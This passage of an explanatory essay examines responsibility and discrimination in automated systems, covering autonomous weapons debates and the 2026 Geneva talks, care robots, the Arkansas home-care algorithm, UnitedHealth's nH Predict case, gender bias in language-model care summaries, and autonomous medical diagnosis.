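Another reply is that states and organisations can be responsible, not just individuals. Under Additional Protocol I, a warring state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. For many violations, the state is responsible whether or not any particular officer knew what the weapon would do. Lauwaert and Oimann also note that a group or organisation can be morally responsible.

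Holding the state responsible is the best answer for the duty to explain and repair. The state has the money and the drone's records, and it can tell a family what went wrong without first finding a culprit. But under current rules a state owes compensation only if it broke the law, and an attack that kills civilians by an honest mistake may be lawful. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. That would help the victims, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a person to feel guilty for the death.

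#### Someone can accept responsibility in advance

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every death in war. They reject the premise about commanders for a different reason. They argue that a high-ranking person could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

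An agreement like this can create a liability, just as someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't. But the guarantor isn't to blame for the friend's default, and a general who took every precaution isn't to blame for the farmer's death just because they signed an agreement. Punishing the general would be closer to scapegoating. The arrangement might still be useful, because a general who expects to answer for every mistake has a strong reason to ask about error rates before the attack.

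#### A gap may be tolerable

The most direct reply is that there doesn't always need to be someone to blame in war. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a responsibility gap would not necessarily be a problem. Two of the three people who wrote the Skerker paper have argued that if a weapon never made mistakes, it would be hard to see why it mattered that nobody could be blamed for one. Real weapons do make mistakes, so this argument helps less than it might seem to.

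Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who defend some autonomous weapons, think the main issue is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that it is a mistake to focus on responsibility. People already accept other risks that can kill without anyone being at fault. A well-tested medicine may kill a few of the patients who take it, and we don't conclude that doctors must stop prescribing it.

However, patients take medicine for their own benefit and can refuse it, whereas nobody asks the people of a town whether they accept the risk from a drone. The comparison is fair only if the drone makes the townspeople safer than the soldiers or bombs the army would otherwise have used. Even then, who bears the risk matters as well as the total number of deaths. A drone that is nine times as likely to flag a civilian man as a civilian woman could kill fewer people overall and still leave the men in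 more danger than before.

The reply about commanders removes most of the supposed gap in responsibility, because most attacks that go badly wrong will involve a risk somebody should have noticed. Some cases remain, but they don't obviously justify a ban, since armies already accept blameless mistakes by soldiers. They do give armies a reason to investigate every wrongful death, because nobody can tell a blameless mistake from a reckless one without looking at the tests and the orders.

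### Is it wrong even when the target is lawful?

The gap argument is most troubling when a weapon makes a mistake. Other critics object to killing by machine even if the machine only ever attacks enemy soldiers. Skerker and colleagues call this kind of objection deontological, meaning that it would still apply even if using the weapon won a just war with the fewest deaths on every side.

Peter Asaro argues that people may not delegate the decision to kill to a machine. He reasons that a machine can't appreciate what a human life is worth, so killing by machine fails to respect human dignity, whoever the target is. The usual reply is that people who use ordinary long-range weapons often don't appreciate the individual lives they take either. A gunner who fires at coordinates on a map may never learn who was there. Skerker and colleagues say that critics of autonomous weapons have found it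 especially difficult to explain why these weapons are worse than ordinary long-range ones in this respect.

#### Nobody decides that this person should die

In later work, Sparrow offers an explanation based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre*. On this view, fighting justly requires an interpersonal relationship with the enemy, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes this person a legitimate target. Sparrow argues that if a machine makes the choice, in some fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is deeply disrespectful.

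Skerker and colleagues raise a problem that Sparrow acknowledges. A machine probably could not break the relationship between the officer and the target unless the machine were a full moral agent. But a full moral agent could itself acknowledge the target's humanity and take the blame.

Two of them have also argued that autonomous weapons could be more respectful than ordinary ones. Nagel objected to attacking an enemy through the lives of its civilians, and a weapon that spared every civilian would fully satisfy that concern. Sparrow replies that sparing civilians isn't the only way to show respect, and that some weapons are evil in themselves because they deny the humanity of the people they target. Skerker and colleagues answer that the weapons people usually put in this category, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, while a robot's bullet hurts no more than a soldier's.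 Sparrow also cites surveys in which people dislike autonomous weapons, but this dislike could as easily come from films as from moral insight.

#### A machine can't have the right reasons

Writers on just war since Augustine have cared about soldiers' motives. A weapon without beliefs or desires can't act for reasons, so it can't kill for the right ones, or for wrong ones such as revenge or racial hatred. If most soldiers kill for bad reasons, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. A critic who objects that these weapons can't kill for the right reasons needs to know why soldiers kill, and has to show that killing without a motive is worse than killing from a bad one.

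#### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues think these objections come close to something true and offer their own account of it. They start from the doctrine that soldiers on both sides are morally equal, so each may attack and be attacked. They describe this as a kind of contract in which soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can reason about morality, understand the value of life and choose not to shoot. They argue that machines can't do this because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. An officer also can't pass permission to kill to a machine, because a machine can't hold a permission. So in their view, an officer who sends a machine to kill soldiers breaks the contract and disrespects those soldiers, even though they are lawful targets.

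This explains why the weapon seems wrong to people who accept that soldiers may kill each other, but it depends on a lot of contested philosophy. Many writers on the ethics of war deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have the same right to kill as those resisting them. Conscripts also pose a problem because they never volunteered for a contract, and Skerker and colleagues set aside the argument for including them. They acknowledge these limits. They aim to state a common feeling precisely, not to convert people who reject the doctrine, and they take no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save.

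Soldiers might not agree to these terms either. A soldier who wants to surrender might prefer to face a machine that reliably recognises raised hands rather than a terrified 19-year-old who doesn't.

The most serious reply is that the officer never transfers the permission to anyone. Wood holds that a drone can't commit an act of its own, so the officer kills with it as with a mine or a homing missile. If so, the contract argument fails for the same reason as the gap argument. Both assume the machine is enough of an agent that the officer isn't the one who kills, and today's weapons don't seem to be agents in that sense.

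A critic could still say that, even if the weapon is only a tool, it matters how much the officer leaves undecided. An officer who tells a drone to spend a week looking for armed men leaves nearly everything undecided, including who will die, while one who sends a missile at a particular tank leaves very little. This is the strongest argument for treating weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at equipment, and it doesn't assume that machines make moral choices.

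### What have states agreed?

States negotiate about autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that also restricts mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on "a set of elements" for a future agreement, without settling whether that agreement would be binding.

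At the end of 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) included measures against data bias and automation bias, and ruled out the idea that the machine could be responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the recognition that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, also stressed the role of humans in the use of force as a way to ensure responsibility.

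#### Arguments in the last week

Delegates at the final session argued about several of the same questions as the philosophers. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, Panama's delegate said that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. Singapore's delegate objected to requiring control throughout an operation, since an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a position between these two, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

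Israel's delegate supported changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because the original order could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the draft still made clear that humans exercise the control.

On September 3, the delegates turned to the word "accountable". According to a second United Nations transcript, Russia wanted the text to describe states and individuals as both responsible under the law and accountable for their decisions. The American delegate asked for more time because some people use "accountable" to mean "responsible", while others use it to mean being held to account after a violation. The chair postponed the issue.

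Delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon had to be predictable and traceable, so that investigators could reconstruct what it did. Türkiye's delegate said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems, which is close to Matthias's premise. Pakistan's delegate agreed but wanted to keep both words, and could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the provision. The ICRC (2026) had defended the provision in an August working paper as one way to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

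#### The text of September 4

The experts adopted their non-binding report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the following week in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires control and human judgment. It also contains measures to reduce risks and measures on responsibility and accountability.

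The description of the weapons depends on the words "is capable of". Hours before the experts adopted the report, the chair explained this phrase, according to a United Nations transcript. It refers to what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for, so an army can't avoid the description by saying that its drone usually has an operator. The chair also said that a weapon is covered if people give it a class of targets and it determines which ones to attack. He or she distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that officers have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

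The final text is also weaker than the drafts in other ways. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations, and refers only to the law of war where earlier versions referred to international law in general. The references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are also gone. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States, which insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The chair had already dropped a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that would be unlawful to use.

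Losing traceability matters most for responsibility. A commander who can't predict roughly what a weapon will do has a better excuse for what it does, and a state that can't reconstruct an attack can't explain it to the victims' families. The chair said the text still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. That preserves part of the idea, but understanding a weapon before an attack doesn't provide a record of what it did.

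The September 3 draft still addressed automation bias and unintended bias in the weapons. Britain, Switzerland and Belgium objected to the addition of "as feasible", fearing it would weaken the duty to prevent or reduce bias, and the chair removed the phrase. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the bias measures among the later deletions. But even in the September 3 draft, they were steps that states "should" take, not requirements.

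Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the common ground "no minor feat".

#### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. The United States and Russia favour national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. At the review conference in November, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

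The experts now have two years to do this. They will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

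The ICRC wants the eventual treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would satisfy most of those who think killing by machine disrespects even a lawful target, whatever their philosophical explanation. The ICRC also wants to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, because these are less likely to be civilian when the weapon strikes. A petrol station can be a military target only because of how an army uses it, so this rule would have prohibited sending the drone to the one in Zaporizhzhia. The convention could adopt such rules only if neither the United States nor Russia blocked them.

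## How do automated systems discriminate in the care of old people?

A year before *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, a consultant on aged care, argued that it is unethical to try to replace real company with robot imitations of it (Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*). Many people seem to share the worry. Prescott cites a European survey in which 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from caring for children, old people and disabled people, while only 7% wanted to ban military robots.

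Ordinary software has probably mattered more so far. Some programs determine how many hours of help a person gets at home or when an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, and others write summaries for social workers.

### Robots and monitors in the home

A care robot may lift someone out of bed, remind them to take pills or keep them company, and a monitor may raise an alarm if they fall. Nobody approves each action, although a relative or nurse may be on the loop, watching from a phone.

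The Sparrows worry that robots will reduce old people's contact with other people. A cleaner who comes twice a week may be the only person an old woman talks to, and if a robot replaces the cleaner, she loses that conversation even if the floors are just as clean. They also worry about deception, because a robot pet may comfort people only if they believe that it cares about them. This worry applies most to someone with dementia who can't tell that it doesn't, since other people can enjoy a doll or a novel without being fooled.

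Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey also worry that care robots could control old people. A robot that can warn an old man about the stairs could also stop him from using them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) weigh society's duty to look after everyone's emotional well-being "regardless of their age" against individual rights, and think the right balance depends partly on a person's age and mental faculties. They still think care robots could make old people less dependent and give them more chances to socialise.

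Machines can also protect privacy. Someone who needs help in the bathroom may prefer a machine to a stranger, and a fall alarm may let them stay out of a nursing home. But a monitor has to send its reports to somebody. *Care, Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) draws on the views of older people and carers to describe the tensions a robot can create among an old person, paid carers and relatives. For example, a daughter might want to hear about every missed meal, while her father would rather she didn't. Whether the robot gives him independence depends on which of them controls its settings.

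In a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow accepts that pessimistic predictions about what robots can do may be wrong. He still thinks a future of care by robots alone would be terrible, because people need respect and recognition from other people, however content a machine makes them. That is plausible, but a carer who has fifteen minutes to wash and dress someone may not offer much recognition either, so a lot depends on what the machine replaces, as with autonomous weapons.

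#### Is it age discrimination?

A robot could be a poor companion for anyone, so these objections alone don't show discrimination. But suppose a council sends human carers to disabled people under 65 and robots to people over 65 with the same needs. If the robots are worse, this is direct discrimination, because the council uses age itself to decide who gets one. The law is more lenient about age than about sex or race, so the council could cite a shortage of carers in its defence, but it would have to explain why old people should bear the whole shortage.

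A real council would be more likely to send robots to everyone who "mainly needs company". If most of those people are old, the claim would be for indirect discrimination. Offering a choice would remove much of the problem, as long as people who refuse the robot still get a carer.

Deborah Hellman's account of discrimination as demeaning treatment fits one version of the complaint well. Giving a retired judge a furry robot seal could mark her as a child, as the prison shorts marked grown men, even if she likes it and the staff mean well. A robotic arm that helps her eat doesn't have that meaning. On harm-based accounts, the test is whether she ends up worse off than she would have been with the other care available to her.

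Age discrimination can also come from the way engineers test a device, even if nobody involved has a low opinion of old people. Developers have often tested fall detectors on healthy young volunteers who fall onto mats on purpose, since they can't ask frail people to fall. An 85-year-old who slides slowly off a chair moves differently, so detectors that do well in the laboratory can miss many real falls.

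The maker should take responsibility for a device it never tested on people like its users. The buyer is usually responsible for the loss of human contact, because a manager decided to cancel the carer's visits. Even if both are careful, a small responsibility gap might remain when a robot hurts someone in a way that neither could have foreseen.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for help at home for people with low incomes who might otherwise have to live in an institution. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of help to give. A nurse gave Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, 56 hours a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

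In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), instead of nurses, to set each person's hours of care. A nurse still visited and asked questions, but the program used about 60 of the answers to put each person in a category, which determined the hours. Almost half of the people in the programme then had their services cut, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Disabled people who sued alleged an average cut of 43% (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). An account in the AI Incident Database describes people who skipped meals or got bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

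Under the old system, people had written rules that explicitly treated old and younger adults unequally. Before 2016 the state ran one programme for adults with physical disabilities and another for frail old people. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that only the first offered attendant care, although the second had some similar services. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the people who sued, said the weekly maximum had been 48 hours for the elderly and 56 for younger people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). When the state brought in the algorithm, it merged the two programmes and offered attendant care to everyone.

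#### Errors that nobody at the bedside could see

During the litigation, lawyers discovered that the company that installed the software had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the care hours of hundreds of people (The Markup (2020)). The company admitted the mistake about cerebral palsy. Brant Fries, who leads the research group that designed the algorithm, disputed that leaving out diabetes was an error, but reported that the omission had reduced help for about 19% of beneficiaries.

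These people lost help because of how the software handled their illness. Whatever a court would call it, this is a serious wrong on a harm-based account, because they were already badly off and the vendor could have avoided at least the coding mistake. It also looks like the case of the careless designer in the hiring example, because someone could have compared the results for people with cerebral palsy before using the software on them.

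The nurses asked the questions in person but had very little influence on the result, which the software calculated. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, recalled them telling clients, "It's not me; it's the computer." Appeals didn't help much either. By De Liban's count, only nine of 196 people won at one stage, mostly on procedural grounds. One mistake came to light when Fries, testifying in court, worked by hand through the assessment of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old plaintiff. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

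A different kind of human involvement might have done more. Fries said that he advises governments to let staff adjust the results and to phase in cuts gradually, and that Arkansas ignored this advice. State officials also decided how many hours of care each category received. The algorithm could estimate that one person needed twice as much help as another, but setting that person's care at 20 hours or 40 was a budget decision.

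#### What the courts decided

In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not properly explained the new method to the people whose hours it cut, and ordered the state to give its reasons in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to each person's health (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016)). In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the state had adopted it without adequate public notice. The state issued an emergency rule the same week. Legislators later allowed the rules to proceed, although the subcommittee's chairman said this was "not the system we want" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*).

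Both judges ruled on notice, and neither found that the algorithm discriminated by age or disability, or that the hours were too few. Notice still matters, because someone who doesn't know that the program didn't account for her diabetes can't complain about it.

In 2019 Arkansas switched to another tool. Nurses employed by Optum, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, ask the questions, and another algorithm sorts people into tiers. Three people sued after the state reduced or ended their care. The state conceded that it had wrongly stopped their services during their appeals, leaving them without help for two to three months, but said this was a mistake. In 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss the case. It held that one of the three, Jacquelyn Dearmore, had a plausible claim that the state's notice was inadequate, but it did not decide whether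 her claim was true.

### nH Predict and the promise of a clinician

UnitedHealth's own case concerns old people leaving hospital. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in places such as nursing homes.

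The families of two dead members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One of the members, Gene Lokken, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth admits that he had physical therapy in early July, that it refused further coverage and his side appealed, and that it did not pay for the services he received after the refusal. It denies wrongdoing (UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026)).

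The plaintiffs say that members paid for a proper review of their claims and that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026)). They allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. The plan documents said that clinicians would make the decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026)). So the absence of a human decision matters here for a reason unrelated to discrimination. A company that promises a clinician will decide but uses a program instead may have broken a contract, even if the program is more accurate.

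A judge has dismissed most of the original claims, several of them because federal Medicare law overrides state law, but allowed those about broken promises in the insurance documents to proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, granting six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request in full or in part (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). On September 1 it let the company add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). When UnitedHealth filed its new answer on September 4, the court had not decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and no trial had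 tested the allegations.

#### What did the reviewers change?

David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy told Ross and Herman, who investigated these algorithms for the news site STAT, that firms call the algorithm "suggestive" but that it becomes "a hard-and-fast rule". The records may show whether he is right. If coverage usually ended on the predicted day, that would partly support him, but a very accurate program would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to count how often reviewers sided with doctors who wanted their patients to stay longer.

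No one has shown in this case that UnitedHealth treated people worse because they were old. The remaining claims don't require proof of that, and nearly everyone with this kind of insurance is old or disabled. To test for age discrimination, someone would have to compare these patients with younger ones who had similar injuries and different insurance.

The appeals process could still disadvantage the oldest and sickest members. Chris Comfort, who helps to run a hospital for dying patients in New York, told Ross and Herman that appeals can last up to two and a half years for people who will die within three months. The same rule applies to a 40-year-old with a broken leg, who can wait to get the money back, but a later review by a human is almost useless to a dying patient.

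### A summary of Mrs Smith

A social worker who takes on a new client may have to read years of notes. Language models can summarize them, and some British and American care providers already use models for this. This seems safer than letting an algorithm set a client's hours of care, because the social worker still makes every decision.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the summaries depend on the client's sex. He took a London council's real descriptions of the needs of 617 old people, whose average age was 82.5, and used a language model to copy each one with the sex changed. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and everything else stayed the same. He left out cases where the swap would have changed the situation, such as those involving a mastectomy or domestic violence. Four models then summarised both versions at six different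 lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries.

Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. The others, BART and T5, were older benchmarks and showed some differences between men and women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference in the topics or words it used, while Gemma showed the most differences.

| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
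| Terms about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

*How often terms appeared in summaries of records that were identical except for sex, from Rickman's study.*

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the same notes described a woman, it wrote that "despite her limitations, she is independent" and able to maintain her personal care. In another pair, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote only "health complications" for the woman. Gemma was mostly leaving out women's problems rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in all the models' summaries, and 11 of those were for women.

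The average gap is small. Across 3,702 Gemma summaries for each sex, a man's summary contained an average of about 4.1 terms for physical health and a woman's about 3.9. Most women's summaries would leave out little by comparison, but a few would leave out a diagnosis or a fall. The models word things differently each time they run, so any single pair of summaries may differ by chance. The overall pattern is more reliable, because it held across several measures and appeared again in about 400 artificial case notes.

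#### From a word to an hour of care

Under England's rules, a council's duty to meet someone's needs depends partly on whether they are "unable" to manage at least two everyday things, such as washing or eating. Gemma used the word "unable" 35% more often for men than for women.

Imagine that a social worker has ten new summaries and time for three visits this week. She puts Mr Smith, whose summary mentions a complex history and poor mobility, near the top, and leaves Mrs Smith, whose summary describes her as independent, until next month. When she does visit, Mrs Smith says she manages fine, as many people do, and the social worker has no reason to ask about the fall that the summary left out. She recommends seven hours of help a week, but would have recommended ten if she had read the full notes.

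Rickman measured the summaries and did not test their effect on decisions. A good assessment in person could correct a bad summary, but he thinks it would be optimistic to expect visits to remove the whole effect. That seems right, since the summary affects both when the visit happens and what the social worker looks for.

The reader of a summary can't easily catch the problem herself. To notice what is missing, she would have to read the notes that the summary was supposed to save her from reading. Even then, she would see only that the model left out a fall, which it could do in anyone's summary. She couldn't tell whether it would have included the fall for a man, because she never sees that summary.

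This may be legally closer to direct discrimination than the career-gap penalty in Ines's case, because here changing only the sex alters the summary. Mrs Smith could rely on the Eastleigh swimming pool case and ask whether she would have got ten hours but for her sex. She would struggle to prove this from one summary, and the council could answer that a person set her hours after meeting her.

Other models show gender bias too. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender reported bias, although researchers who find none may be less likely to publish. Llama 3 may not do as well on other tasks, since Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in it than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia material. He tested small versions of the models, and far more capable models are now available.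 The records were also short, at 200 to 500 words, and came from one part of London.

A council therefore can't learn from this study whether its own software is fair, but it can use its method to find out. Rickman published the code, and wants regulators to require such tests for sex, ethnicity and other protected characteristics. Testing for age would need more care, because changing a person's age from 84 to 44 can change what the rest of their record means. A council that buys a summariser without testing it for sex bias has less excuse for not knowing about any bias than the social worker who trusted the software.

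## What happens when a machine makes the diagnosis?

A social worker who relies on a poor summary still decides what help Mrs Smith gets. But in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that gives patients a result no doctor has checked. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

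### An eye test without an eye doctor

An assistant at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software checks that the pictures are good enough and looks for signs such as small haemorrhages. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. Otherwise, guidelines recommend another test in a year. The specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. Nobody checks the people it clears, which makes a miss the more serious error.

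Doctors describe a test by its *sensitivity*, the share of ill people it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, measured both with 900 people at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff ran the program after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider pictures and a scan of each retina. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images, and the program's results were compared with their grades.

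The program flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. Of the 25 people it missed, only one had disease that threatened their sight. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand had found 33% to 73% of cases. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program, but the reading centre did the grading.

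#### Did it work equally well for everyone?

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity or specificity. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because if Black participants had the disease at the average rate, only about 56 of them had it, and a difference of several percentage points in sensitivity could easily go unnoticed. The only significant difference was that the program gave fewer false alarms to people over 65, probably because younger retinas reflect light in a way that can look like disease.

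Accuracy figures also leave out people who don't get a usable result. The analysis excluded 73 participants, 40 because the reading centre's grading was incomplete and 33 because the program couldn't get good enough pictures. The trial's counts show that they were not a random selection:

| Participants | Excluded | Total | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34 | 265 | 13% |
| White | 34 | 557 | 6% |
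| 65 or over | 35 | 288 | 12% |
| Under 65 | 38 | 604 | 6% |
| Cloudy or ungradable lens | 35 | 120 | 29% |
| Other lenses | 38 | 772 | 5% |

*People missing from the accuracy figures, calculated from the counts in Abràmoff and colleagues' trial.*

Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the people they analysed and those they couldn't. But comparing the Black and White participants directly shows a gap that is hard to explain by chance. It isn't clear how much of the gap came from the program and how much from the reading centre. A patient without a result doesn't count as a missed case, but still needs an appointment with an eye doctor, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

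The program looks only for diabetic disease, while a doctor might also notice signs of other conditions. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program did not flag six of them.

For many patients, though, the alternative to automated screening is no examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in a randomised trial, all the young people with diabetes who were offered autonomous screening completed it. A slightly less accurate test can prevent more blindness than a better one that people don't take, especially in groups with few eye doctors nearby.

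The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, instead of leaving it with the clinic's doctors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this innovative but exceptional. The arrangement resembles the "blank check" that some philosophers want generals to sign for autonomous weapons, but it makes more sense here because the company can pay compensation, knows its error rates and can improve the program.

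### Newer systems that work alone

Other companies now sell autonomous eye tests. In 2024 AEYE Health received FDA clearance for one that uses a handheld camera. Retinal Physician reported a sensitivity of 92–93%, a specificity of 89–94%, and a result for more than 99% of patients. In August 2026 a team that included company staff published results from three studies with over 1,200 patients (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). Producing a result for nearly everyone matters for fairness, given which patients were missing from the IDx-DR figures.

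In September 2026 the German company Vara received European certification for software that can report some mammograms (breast X-rays) as normal without a radiologist seeing them (TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026)). As with the eye test, no human is involved when the software finds nothing. Utah is piloting software that renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without human involvement, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

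The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that in August the agency proposed grading their risk by how autonomous they are and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make it important to monitor each group of patients separately.

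### Why a system can fail some patients

#### Thin data

A program learns less about people who are rare in its training data. *Applied artificial intelligence in dentistry* notes that most studies of diagnostic models in that field use data from a single centre, whose patients may be similar to one another. Testing a model on similar patients won't reveal whether it fails for another group, and neither will an overall accuracy figure if few of the patients tested belong to that group.

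#### Labels from past diagnoses

More data doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same heart disease, and their doctors diagnosed 80 of the men and 60 of the women. A program that copied those diagnoses perfectly would miss twice as many women as men. If its developers tested it against the same records, it would score 100% for both sexes. The reading centre in the eye trial avoided this problem by grading everyone's eyes afresh, including those of people no doctor had diagnosed.

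#### The wrong target

Developers can also have accurate data about the wrong thing. The best-known example is a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more help from nurses. It didn't diagnose illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one hospital.

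The program had no information about race. It led to unequal treatment in the following way:

1. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.
3. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.
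4. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.
5. The hospital used the scores to offer help, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

Two men might both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees his doctors regularly, and his care will cost $9,000 next year. The other can't get time off work and misses appointments, so his care will cost $7,000. The program can predict both figures exactly and still put the second man lower on the list, although he may need the help more.

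At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically considered patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking how accurately the software predicted costs would not have exposed the problem, because it was about equally accurate for both races.

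Doctors could also consider patients with lower scores, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

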